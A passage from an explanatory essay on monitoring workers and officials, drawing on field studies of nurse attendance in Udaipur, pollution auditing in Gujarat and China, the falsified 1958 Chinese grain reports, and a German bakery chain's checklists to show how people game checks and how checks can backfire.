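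The nurse had to sign and stamp a register on the wall at 9 a.m., around midday and at 3 p.m. The stamping machine printed the date and time, and a locked case and a password protected it from tampering. Each month, Seva Mandir counted the absences and sent them to the health administration. A nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days would lose pay for each absence. If she did so in a second month, the government would suspend her.

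The researchers judged the scheme by sending people to the centres unannounced, rather than relying on the register. The visitors took a dated photograph with the nurse in it if they could find her. The table shows how often they found the nurse on Mondays at centres with one nurse.

| Period | Monitored nurses present | Comparison nurses present |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
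| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 | about 25% | about 35% |

The 30% figure is rough because visits to comparison centres began only in September. At centres with two nurses, the monitored nurse's attendance fell from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007. That was no better than in the comparison group, so the scheme had lost its effect within eighteen months of starting.

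The registers show no rise in recorded absences as attendance fell. Instead, nurses had more "exempt days", when they were supposedly at a meeting or doing health work elsewhere, and more days with a broken machine. Some of the machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until she got a new one, which she could get only if the monitor found her at the centre, so she had an incentive to stay away.

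Exempt days did more damage because they counted as attendance. In a month with four Mondays, a nurse with two exempt days could stay at home on the other two and be counted as absent for only half.

Only the nurse's superiors at the larger health centre above hers, who also paid her salary, could confirm that an exemption was genuine. They refused to give the researchers a list of exempt days. The increase was in field work such as surveys and immunisation, where nobody could check whether the nurse had turned up, rather than in official meetings. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the superiors either handed out these excuses or let nurses invent them.

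The district's chief health officer could have stopped the rise in exemptions, since Seva Mandir sent him graphs of it. But the penalties were the idea of the head of the district, while the health officials had to listen to the nurses' complaints. Cancelling the scheme would have been embarrassing, because it required nurses to come to work only half the time. Granting exemptions was easier, and it left the head of the district with no broken rule to punish. Patients did not object either. Few people used the centres, and the number had not risen even while the nurses were coming to work.

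J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply the incentives. This goes a little too far, since supervisors in Paraguay used their discretion well when they chose which agents to track. But that choice didn't require them to dock anyone's pay. In Udaipur, the people who could excuse an absence would otherwise have had to impose the penalty and deal with an angry nurse. The power to grant exceptions should therefore belong to someone who doesn't manage the people asking for them. Seva Mandir had earlier halved teachers' absences with a similar system in its own schools, where it didn't have to work through a health administration.

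### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor they chose and paid. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the factory's water and air pollution. Factories in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings.

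Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
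- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

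The back-checks covered a fifth of the readings, but the resulting score set the fee for every audit, so an auditor couldn't safely invent the rest. But the score averaged errors across pollutants, so an auditor who overstated one and understated another could look accurate. A principal who copies the scheme should score each reading separately.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to take second readings at plants in the old system, to compare with the reports from those plants' auditors. False reporting was clearest in the readings for soot and other particles. The table shows the share of plants with readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

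| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks found no cluster of readings just under the limit. Without them, the clustering in the auditors' reports could have been innocent, since a factory that wants to save money will clean up just enough to meet the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% were.

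Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once and reported more violations in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had good reason to believe those readings, because the same plants had long records of violations.

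The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

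### Which part of the reform worked

The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it does offer some evidence, which is strongest for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when the bonus began. Reported pollution at plants in the old system did not jump. The researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but it is hard to think of another change that would affect only one group.

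The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. In the old system, auditors did not know that anyone might recheck their readings. Those who had recently had a plant back-checked began to report more accurately, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

A higher fee alone would probably not have worked. Duflo and colleagues estimate that auditors in the new system earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but that taking real measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. The fee made honest work affordable, but an auditor with no fear of back-checks would still have made more money by inventing the measurements and keeping the fee.

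The data don't isolate the effects of assigning auditors randomly or paying them from a central pool, so the case for both rests on reasoning. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors business, and occasional back-checks might not outweigh that. Plants that still paid their auditors could make the fee depend on the result.

The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. They also warn that the effect could fade if the back-checkers began to collude. Kofman and Lawarrée's model gives a reason for concern, because the auditors always knew they came first and the colleges always knew they came second. Because the research team assigned the auditors, the experiment did not test whether the regulator would have run the system as strictly by itself. The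 nurses' scheme in Udaipur also looked like a success, but only for its first six months.

### Setting up the checks

Someone designing a system of checks can apply these lessons in the following order. Rechecking comes later because it does little good while the people under inspection can still hire and pay a lenient inspector.

1. Measure the present system before changing it. Send someone unannounced to repeat a sample of recent inspections, and compare the two sets of results. A cluster of reports just inside a limit is suspicious if the repeat measurements don't show it too.
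2. Take the choice of inspector away from the people he inspects. A lottery is best, because nobody can then earn business through leniency. Where an inspector needs a long time to learn the work, as a financial auditor does, he can keep the same assignment for several years.
3. Pay him from a common pool, at a rate that covers honest work. Those he inspects can contribute to the pool, but what they pay must not depend on his findings.
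4. Have someone else recheck a random share of his work without notice, and let the results affect his pay for all of it. The rechecker should have no other business with the people under inspection. To check the rechecker in turn, the principal can use Rahman's method and occasionally give him a case to which she already knows the answer, such as a water sample that she has had a laboratory measure.
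5. Decide in advance who may excuse a failure, and do not give that power to the direct superior. List the acceptable excuses, require evidence that a third person can check, and limit how many each person can have. Leave excused days out of the attendance rate instead of counting them as attendance. Faulty equipment should excuse nobody for more than a few days, and the person who reports the fault should have to bring the equipment in. Seva Mandir adopted a rule like this in September 2007, after the damage was done.

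In the workshop, the owner can choose an outside inspector's days at random, pay him herself and keep the right to excuse a bad day's work. In a larger organisation, she should ask every month for the number of exceptions granted as well as the number of violations. If violations fall while exceptions rise, she should send someone to check before treating the fall as an improvement.

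## Detecting false reports from below

Suppose the crate workshop has grown into a company with forty workshops, and the owner wants to know how many crates it can deliver next month. Each foreman gives a figure to a regional manager, who reports to a director, who reports to her. The total can go wrong in three ways. Someone may mishear a figure or round it carelessly, like the people in Williamson's message chains. Someone may adjust it towards the number he thinks she expects. Or someone may inflate it because he has a target to meet or a rival to beat.

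These errors follow different patterns. Careless mistakes fall on both sides of the truth, so most of them cancel out across forty reports. Figures shaded to match the boss's opinion change when a more pessimistic director takes over, even if nothing has changed in the workshops. Inflated figures are too high, especially where somebody's promotion depends on them.

### Agreeing with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that shading can arise without a vain boss, simply because a firm wants people to work hard and has only a supervisor's opinion to judge them by.

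Suppose the owner asks a foreman what share of last year's broken crates broke because of bad nailing. Nobody can know for certain, so she judges how carefully he investigated by comparing his answer with her own rough guess. If he has no idea what she thinks, he does best to investigate properly and report what he finds, because a careful answer is most likely to be close to hers. But if he finds 20% and has gathered from her remarks that she believes it is about 40%, he does better to report 30%.

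If she knows he splits the difference, she can work back from his answer of 30% to the 20% he found. But she doesn't know exactly what he thought her opinion was. If he thought she believed 50%, his answer of 30% would mean he had found only 10%. Her corrections may be right on average, but she still loses part of what he learned. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that people stay honest, and that the urge to conform tends to centralise decisions.

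An owner who accepted this argument would hide her opinion until the foreman had answered, and would keep her foremen from comparing answers. The blog post *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, points out that real bosses with yes-men instead make their views plain. One explanation it offers is that these bosses have bosses of their own, who think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. This is a conjecture, but it fits a middle manager, who may care more about how a report looks to his superior than about what he could learn from it.

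### A message that passes through several people

People also change messages to get a different decision. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, analysed chains of people who all want to influence the person at the top and cannot prove anything they say.

Suppose the right number of crates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the worker knows it. He always wants ten more than the right number. The owner can't rely on an exact figure from him, because he would inflate it, but she can believe him if he says only whether the number is below or above 30. She orders 15 crates if he says "low" and 65 if he says "high", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. When the right number is exactly 30, he wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. He prefers the smaller order when the right number is below 30 and the larger one when it is above 30,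 so he tells the truth.

Suppose the worker's message goes through a foreman who wants 20 crates more than the right number. When he hears "low", the right number is 15 on average, so he would like 35. That is closer to 15 than to 65, and he passes the message on unchanged. A foreman who wants 80 more would turn every "low" into "high". The owner would expect this, ignore him and order 50 every day. A foreman starts to misreport once he wants more than 25 extra crates.

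A chain of ten foremen who each want 20 more therefore loses nothing, while a single foreman who wants 80 more makes the message worthless wherever he is in the chain. In Williamson's formula, by contrast, every added level increases the loss. Ambrus and colleagues proved that, in chains where nobody acts at random, the order of the intermediaries doesn't matter, a more biased intermediary never lets more information through, and no intermediary can improve on direct communication. Mahzoon (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, reached a similar conclusion about people who can conceal what they know. If the person at the top has only two options, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much she learns, however long the chain is.

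These conclusions can fail when an intermediary is unpredictable. Suppose the worker wants 30 crates more than the right number. If he reports directly, the owner can't believe anything he says. If he reports through a cautious foreman who wants ten crates fewer than the right number, the formulas in the *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) give one possible outcome in which some information gets through. The worker says "low" when the right number is below 20 and "high" otherwise, and the foreman changes three in eight of the "high" messages to "low". The owner orders 40 crates on "low" and 60 on "high". The worker is willing to admit to a low number because "low" no longer leads to a tiny order. The owner's average squared error falls by only 12%. The foreman doesn't have to choose at random, because if the others are slightly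 unsure how cautious he is, he can follow a fixed rule and still be unpredictable to them.

Giving the worker a second way to reach the owner helps more. Suppose the worker wants only ten extra crates and tells two foremen separately, both of whom want 80 extra. If their reports differ, the owner assumes the worst and orders nothing, which neither foreman wants. So neither will change the message alone, and it reaches her intact. But both foremen would gain by agreeing to say "high", so this arrangement has the same weakness as Kofman and Lawarrée's pair of supervisors.

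### The grain reports of 1958

In 1958, Chinese officials sent Beijing some of the most damaging false reports on record. Mao Zedong had launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid industrial growth that put farmers into communes and moved millions of workers out of farming. Famine followed, lasting from 1959 to 1961, and estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

In *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) compared 22 provinces' reported harvests for 1958 with their real output. Every province had exaggerated. Shandong reported 50 million tons when it had harvested about 12 million, an overstatement of 308%. Sichuan, the most populous province, reported double its real harvest. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13%. Its strength was heavy industry, so its officials perhaps had less to gain from reporting a huge harvest.

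Officials competed with one another as well as trying to please Mao. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat yield equivalent to about 15 tonnes per hectare. Other places claimed more within days, and by late September the highest claim was about 64 tonnes. Claims for rice rose from about 24 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in September. Mao promoted enthusiasts and punished sceptics, so an official who reported an ordinary harvest risked looking like an opponent.

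The false figures did so much harm because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. From 1955 to 1957, it had given each area a fixed quota based on past yields. In 1958 it switched to estimates of the coming harvest, so an exaggerated estimate now increased the amount an area had to hand over. In 1959 the harvest fell by 15%, but the state took at least 10% more grain than the year before. The leaders, who had been worrying about a surplus, cut the area sown with grain by about 10% and exported 4.16 million tons, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

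China's leaders knew that the grain reports were exaggerated. In November 1958, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tons that already allowed for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real figure was about 200 million. In Prendergast's model, the superior knows how much subordinates shade their reports and corrects for it, but the vice-premier had to guess and greatly underestimated the exaggeration.

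The leaders also had little to check the reports against. The state had closed the private grain markets, so they could not detect a shortage from rising prices. The press was celebrating record harvests, and local officials staged the leaders' inspection tours. Local statisticians answered to local leaders. The head of the national statistics bureau advised its provincial directors to report whatever pleased those leaders and keep the genuine figures in case Beijing later asked for them.

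### What the central government knew

Fan and colleagues could not directly observe what officials knew in 1959, so they inferred it from how those officials allocated grain. The central government decided how much grain each province sent elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain they collected to sell back to hungry villages. If both levels knew about the famine and wanted to relieve it, the worst-hit provinces should have sent out less and sold back more.

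The table shows how much each amount changed for every tonne by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

| Year | Grain sent out of the province | Grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −0.28 tonnes | +0.22 tonnes |
| 1956 | −0.29 | +0.26 |
| 1959 | No clear change | +0.15 |
| 1960 | No clear change | +0.11 |
| 1961 | −0.12 | +0.05 |

After the floods of 1954 and 1956, the central government reduced its demands on the provinces that had lost their crops. In 1959 and 1960 it did not, although provincial officials were already returning grain to the villages. The pattern is similar whether the researchers measure the famine's severity by deaths or by the number of survivors born in those years. They conclude that the provinces knew of the famine about two years before the central government acted.

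The grain figures are good evidence that provincial officials knew, but weaker evidence that Beijing did not, because a government that knew and kept exporting would have left the same pattern. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao couldn't have accepted millions of deaths among the peasants who were his main supporters, and that he changed course once he understood. But this is an argument about his motives, and other historical evidence counts against it.

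*Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) reports that in late 1958 Mao condemned practices that had already led to starvation and deaths, and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause. But after the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a meeting in Lushan in July 1959, Mao revived it alongside a harsh new campaign against doubters. The historian Frank Dikötter, who worked in Chinese party archives, goes further in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010), writing that Mao received many reports about conditions in the countryside and still pressed for more grain.

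Even Fan and colleagues mention a few reports of shortages that reached Beijing in 1959. The leaders told local officials to deal with the problem, and months later the same officials replied that it was under control, although the famine had worsened. A frank report on mass starvation in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, reached Mao in October 1960. According to a London Review of Books review of *Tombstone*, a history of the famine, investigators were in the provinces within a month, and by early 1961 the government had reversed its policies.

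The leaders knew that people were going hungry, but they may not have known how many or how badly the harvest had failed. False reports can explain why the leaders cut the sown area and planned for a surplus, but not why they let officials investigate themselves or purged the minister who told them that the figures were false. By the end of 1959, the leaders' own decisions had made it much harder for them to learn the truth.

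### A quota that could not adjust

Some of the deaths would probably have occurred even with honest reports. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that rural areas as a whole kept nearly three times as much food as people needed to survive, so the famine must have depended on how unevenly that food was distributed. They also found that death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person during the famine, but not in other years.

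Their explanation is that the state set quotas in advance and took a larger share from more productive regions. Suppose two regions have equal populations, and each needs 100 tonnes of grain to live normally and 75 to survive. One usually harvests 200 tonnes and the other 120. The state plans to take everything above 100, so it sets quotas of 100 and 20. Both harvests then fall by 15%, to 170 and 102, but the quotas stay the same. The productive region keeps 70 tonnes and starves, while the poorer one keeps 82 and survives. If they had shared the remaining grain equally, each would have had 76 tonnes, just enough to survive.

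Nobody in this example has lied. Meng and colleagues estimate that the mechanism accounts for 32% to 43% of the famine deaths. They calculated expected harvests from past production and its growth, so the estimate doesn't rely on the inflated harvest reports of 1958.

Fan and colleagues reply that the state had adjusted quotas before. When the Yangtze flooded in 1954, it cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons and sent grain in. Meng and colleagues agree that relief arrived that year, but say it was not in proportion to each region's losses. The example also shows only that the system could respond to news nobody had a reason to suppress, since a flood is hard to hide and no official has to take the blame for it.

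The two explanations are compatible. Inflated reports could raise a quota, which the inflexible system would then enforce after the harvest had failed. Inflexible quotas may also have been a defence against false reports. Meng and colleagues point out that local leaders had often understated harvests to keep more grain, and a quota set in advance reduces the gain from doing so. They also note that the central government blamed the famine on local leaders' exaggerated harvest reports. That explanation suited the people who had set the quotas, which is a reason to be careful with it.

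### Air readings before and after automation

China's air-pollution figures are easier to check because satellites measure the same air. The central government judged city leaders partly on pollution, but the cities' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them without validation. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. From 2008, the US embassy in Beijing published its own hourly readings. These were typically higher than the official statistics, which the public began to doubt.

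The government then automated the monitoring stations, with deadlines for the first two groups of cities at the start of 2013 and 2014. The instruments for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same, but their readings now went straight to the central government in real time. The new system also raised an alert when neighbouring stations gave conflicting readings.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used the change to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding. They applied a regression discontinuity design to 654 stations in 123 cities. For each station, they compared the trend in readings up to the day its city automated with the trend afterwards, and measured the gap between the two on that day. Real pollution changes with the weather and the season, but it should not jump on the day a city connects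 its monitors, so a sudden gap indicates a change in reporting.

Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre after automation and stayed high. The researchers describe this as a 35% increase, but the 2019 working paper shows that they divided by the average after automation. Relative to the lower readings before automation, the increase was probably more than 50%. Satellite data showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

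The cities could automate before their deadlines, and half of those in the first group did. A city with something to hide might have chosen a season when pollution was falling, which would have disguised the jump. The researchers therefore adjusted for the month and the weather, and looked separately at cities that automated on the deadline.

Greenstone and colleagues made separate estimates for 74 cities and found clear underreporting in 33. In 12 of these, the jump in reported pollution was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more.

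Automation protected the readings as they were sent to Beijing, but officials could still interfere with the air reaching the instruments. Some sprayed water near the stations. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

A city leader could also make real cuts in pollution, but only near the monitoring stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, follow earlier research by Axbard and Deng in assuming that a factory affects a station's readings if it is within about 15 kilometres. A leader who cares only about the figures has a reason to restrain those factories and ignore the rest. Monitoring can still do some good. Fisman and colleagues cite Axbard and Deng's estimate that real-time monitoring reduced fine-particle pollution by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms per cubic metre.

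### When cities began to buy from their monitors

In 2016, the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It chose the firm for each city and paid for the work, much as the reformers in Gujarat had done with auditors. But the cities could still buy other things from the same firms, such as extra monitoring stations for industrial zones.

Fisman and colleagues compared how often each city contracted with its assigned firm and with the other five firms, before and after the reform. They looked at pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018. In 2015, such a pair had a contract in 12.5% of quarters. After the reform, the chance of a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the assigned firms than for the others.

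The increase came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the time of the 2018 national congress and could still expect promotion. Cities whose secretary was 58 or older, and had little chance of promotion, showed no such increase. This counts against the innocent explanation that a firm with staff and equipment already in a city can supply it more easily, because that advantage should not depend on the secretary's age.

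After a city signed its first contract with its assigned firm, the pollution that its stations reported fell by 3.3% to 5%, but satellite readings did not change. Local officials also penalised fewer factories within 15 kilometres of a station for air pollution, relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Penalties for water, noise and other pollution did not shift in this way. The factories near stations tended to be larger and dirtier, so the city apparently went easier on the plants that most affected its economy and air quality.

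The researchers roughly estimate that collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the air quality improvement from monitoring in more polluted cities with these contracts. This figure is much less certain than the others because they divided one small estimate by another from a different study. The evidence on reported pollution is also imperfect. Satellite readings track ground readings only loosely, so they could miss a real improvement of a few percent. The cities also chose when to sign, so something else might have changed at the same time, although the reported figures showed no unusual trend beforehand.

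### Testing reports for falsehood

An owner who suspects her foremen's figures can begin by comparing them with a measure the foremen don't control. If they report record output, timber purchases and deliveries to customers should have risen too. A truly independent measure can be hard to find. Fisman and colleagues decided against a more detailed set of pollution maps because its makers had used the official ground readings to build it. The comparison also can't detect a lie smaller than the usual difference between the two measures. A constant gap may be harmless, since two measures can differ even when nobody lies, so she should look most closely at a gap that widens after someone gains a reason to cheat.

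When a rule depends on a threshold, she can look for reports that cluster on the favourable side. Researchers did this with China's old air-pollution index and found too many readings just below the threshold of 100, much like the auditors' readings in Gujarat. The test needs only the reports themselves, but it finds only lies that people tell to get across the threshold. A bureau that took 30% off every reading would leave no cluster, and neither would an official who claimed a harvest four times its real size. As Greenstone and colleagues point out, a cluster also doesn't show whether people cheat further from the threshold. People who know about the test can also avoid round numbers and narrow margins.

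A change in how the organisation measures output offers another chance to detect false reports. The owner could replace the foremen's daily tallies with a counter on the loading dock, starting on different dates in different workshops, and look for a sudden drop in reported output on each date. She should choose the dates herself and keep the definition of a crate the same, or the drop may have another cause. The test measures only the cheating that the new method stops, so a foreman who sends the same crate past the counter twice will produce no drop. It will also miss a foreman who hears about the counter and starts telling the truth a month early. If a foreman works harder from the day the counter arrives, the extra crates will hide part of his earlier exaggeration.

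When a principal relies on a monitor, she also needs a list of all his dealings with the people he measures, not just the monitoring fee. She should compare these with the dealings of similar firms that have no power over the figures. Fisman and colleagues could do this because China published its government contracts, but since 2024 the public database has shown only the last three years. Even a full list of contracts misses cash, favours, promises of future work and purchases through a relative's company. An increase in the monitor's business is a reason to recheck his readings, but it doesn't prove that he falsified them in return.

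These tests do little to catch a foreman who repeats what his boss believes, because his figure may look ordinary. To find him, the owner can ask for an estimate before she gives her own, or have two managers with different opinions ask the same question separately. If the answer depends on who asked, she should check the original records. The Chinese statisticians who kept their genuine figures had information that Beijing lacked, but somebody had to ask them for it and make it safe for them to answer.

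## Recognising when monitoring does harm

An owner who finds that her foremen's figures are false will probably want more forms, counters and visits. The calculations so far have included only the expense of these controls, which can also make the work worse. People may neglect whatever the owner doesn't measure, stop doing favours for someone who seems to distrust them, or follow a rule they know to be wrong for the case in front of them.

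### Paying for the task that shows

Suppose a worker nails crates and also maintains the saw. He makes two crates an hour, worth $10 each. The first hour he spends on the saw each day saves $60 in later repairs, the second saves $30 and the third only $10. The owner's visits keep him working for eight hours a day, and he has no preference between the two tasks. On a flat wage, he therefore divides his time as she asks, spending six hours nailing and two on the saw.

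She can count the crates but can't tell how well he looks after the saw, because it may not break down for months, and then perhaps for a reason unrelated to his care. She offers him a bonus of $1 a crate. An hour of nailing now earns him an extra $2, while an hour of looking after the saw earns him no bonus, so he neglects it. He also stays for a ninth hour, which costs him $1.50 worth of effort.

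| Per day | Flat wage only | Bonus for crates | Bonus for crates and saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours nailing | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Hours on the saw | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Value of crates | $120 | $180 | $140 |
| Repairs avoided | $90 | $0 | $90 |
| Total value | $210 | $180 | $230 |
| Total after paying bonuses | $210 | $162 | $212 |

Crate output rises by half, so the bonus looks like a success until the repair bills arrive. In the last column, the owner can measure the work on the saw and pays $2 an hour for up to two hours of it. The bonus for crates is then worth paying.

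Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the general model of this problem. With a single measure of performance, the worker gets a fixed sum plus α for each unit measured, and the combined gain of owner and worker is

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ².

Here t is the effort the worker puts into each task, B is the value of that effort to the owner and C is its cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income uncertain, which depends on his dislike of risk, r, and the variance of the measurement error, σ². The fixed sum drops out because it only moves money between them. The owner sets α, but the worker chooses t to suit himself. A higher α makes him work harder but also draws him away from the unmeasured task, and if the owner loses enough from that, the best α is zero. The saw example involves no risk, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out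 that their argument doesn't need any.

This may be why so many employers pay flat wages even when they could measure part of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would drive out curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, the formula bonus for agricultural agents in Punjab led them to visit the same farmers again and again.

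The owner has remedies besides a flat wage. She could split the job, paying one worker by the crate and another a flat wage to look after the saws in several workshops. She could also stop all nailing at a fixed hour, so that the worker then has nothing more profitable to do than look after the saw. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat restrictions like this as a substitute for incentives, and expect to find more of them where performance is hard to measure. An employer can safely allow a salesman on commission more private business in working hours than an official on a fixed salary.

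Monitoring doesn't always narrow people's effort in this way. In a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) made monitors' activity more visible to remote workers without changing anyone's pay. The workers improved on parts of the task that earned them no direct payment. The harm in the saw example comes from the bonus, and an owner who only counted crates would not have caused it unless the worker thought the count affected his prospects.

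### Control as a sign of distrust

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a different kind of harm in a laboratory game. An agent chose how much to do for a principal, who could first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one, and most of those who did less said they took it as a sign of distrust.

The effect on the principal's payoff was not consistently good or bad. The workshop example suggests how this can happen. Suppose seven of ten workers would tidy up for 30 minutes without being asked and the other three would just leave, an average of 21 minutes. The owner then makes five minutes compulsory. The three now do five minutes, but the seven are offended and do only 15, so the average falls to 12. If she instead demands 25 minutes and everyone does exactly that, the average is 25. A mild rule can therefore be worse than either a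 strict rule or none, because it offends the willing workers and gets little out of the others.

A laboratory game can't show whether such resentment lasts in a job people do every day, where they may get used to a rule or find they need it.

### Two checklists in a German bakery chain

In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) studied monitoring in a bakery chain with 145 shops. The company used 22 checklists, and staff had complained about them. In interviews, workers estimated that they spent more than five hours a week on the lists, and store managers estimated that they spent more than eight.

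Workers singled out five lists as slow and of little use. The company insisted on keeping the three that concerned baking, which left the operational checklist and the daily protocol. On the operational checklist, staff signed every day that they had, for example, handled the doughnuts correctly and smiled at customers. In the daily protocol, they recorded the cash in each till, sold-out products, computer faults and messages for the next shift. Headquarters seldom looked at either form, but it could dismiss someone for falsifying one.

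From April 2021 to January 2022, the company dropped both lists in a randomly chosen half of its shops. Staff there still had to do the same tasks in the same way, and undercover shoppers continued to score them. Before anyone knew which shops would lose the lists, the researchers phoned the 15 regional managers, who each oversaw about ten shops, and asked which shops the change would work in. They expected it to work in about half.

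| | All shops | Success predicted | Success not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on sales | +2.7% | +5.2% | None |
| Store managers who quit, lists kept | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Store managers who quit, lists dropped | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The overall effect on sales falls just short of statistical significance. The researchers found no increase in waste and theft and no drop in the undercover shoppers' scores, so the lists seem to have prevented very little.

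Overall staff turnover did not change, but different people left. Turnover fell by 35% among trained workers, most of whom had served a three-year apprenticeship, and rose by 20% among untrained workers, perhaps because they had relied on the lists to know what to do. The company benefited, since the researchers estimated that replacing a trained worker cost about €6,000 and replacing an untrained one about €720. A company with mostly untrained workers might have lost money from the same change.

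The regional managers' predictions mattered because the average combined two quite different groups of shops. When explaining their predictions, the managers mostly said that a team could deal with problems by itself, and in about a third of cases that its members would be glad to see the lists go. Headquarters could not easily have made the same predictions from its records, because the shop characteristics that the researchers tested, such as past sales and average length of service, explained only about 14% of the variation in them. The managers do not seem to have made their predictions come true by helping the shops they had backed, since removing the lists did not change how often they visited. But the contrast between the two groups is less certain than the 5.2% figure, because the researchers used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided one, and some of the differences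 only just passed it.

*Bürokratieabbau* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief in German, recommends giving middle managers more freedom to decide. The researchers' own results give little support for this in this case. Dropping the lists did no measurable harm to sales in shops whose managers had been sceptical, so letting those managers keep them would have gained the company nothing. Managers' local knowledge is more valuable when a control helps in some places and hurts in others.

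Distrust seems to explain more of the effect than lost time does. Surveyed workers in shops without the lists reported more trust between headquarters and staff, and more commitment to their shop. Sales rose no more in shops that had spent longer on the daily protocol. However, only about a third of workers answered the survey, and the company had announced the change with a message about how much it trusted them, so those shops received an expression of trust as well as less paperwork. The effect of the message alone would probably have faded, but the effect on sales was still about 3% in the second five months.

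After the experiment, the company abolished the operational checklist everywhere and brought back the daily protocol. The experiment had removed both lists at once, so the company could not tell from the sales figures which one had been hurting sales, and it relied on staff opinion instead. Store managers rated how good a decision it had been to drop each list on a seven-point scale, and the average was 6.0 for the operational checklist but only 3.1 for the protocol. Some managers used the protocol to coordinate production between shifts.

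### Telling workers why

The bakery gave its staff a reason for the change, and another experiment suggests that this may have mattered. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, hired people online to enter data. According to the design in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, everyone worked for two hours while software sent a screenshot every ten minutes. For a further six hours of work, the researchers randomly varied whether the surveillance continued and whether they justified that decision by the person's performance so far.

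On average, surveillance made no significant difference to performance, but failing to explain the decision to watch a worker or to stop did make a difference. Clark gives the size of the effects among the 434 workers in *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, a university news article. Slower workers who stayed under surveillance without an explanation produced about 17% less than slower workers who could switch it off. Faster workers who could switch it off without an explanation produced 17% less than faster workers who remained under surveillance.

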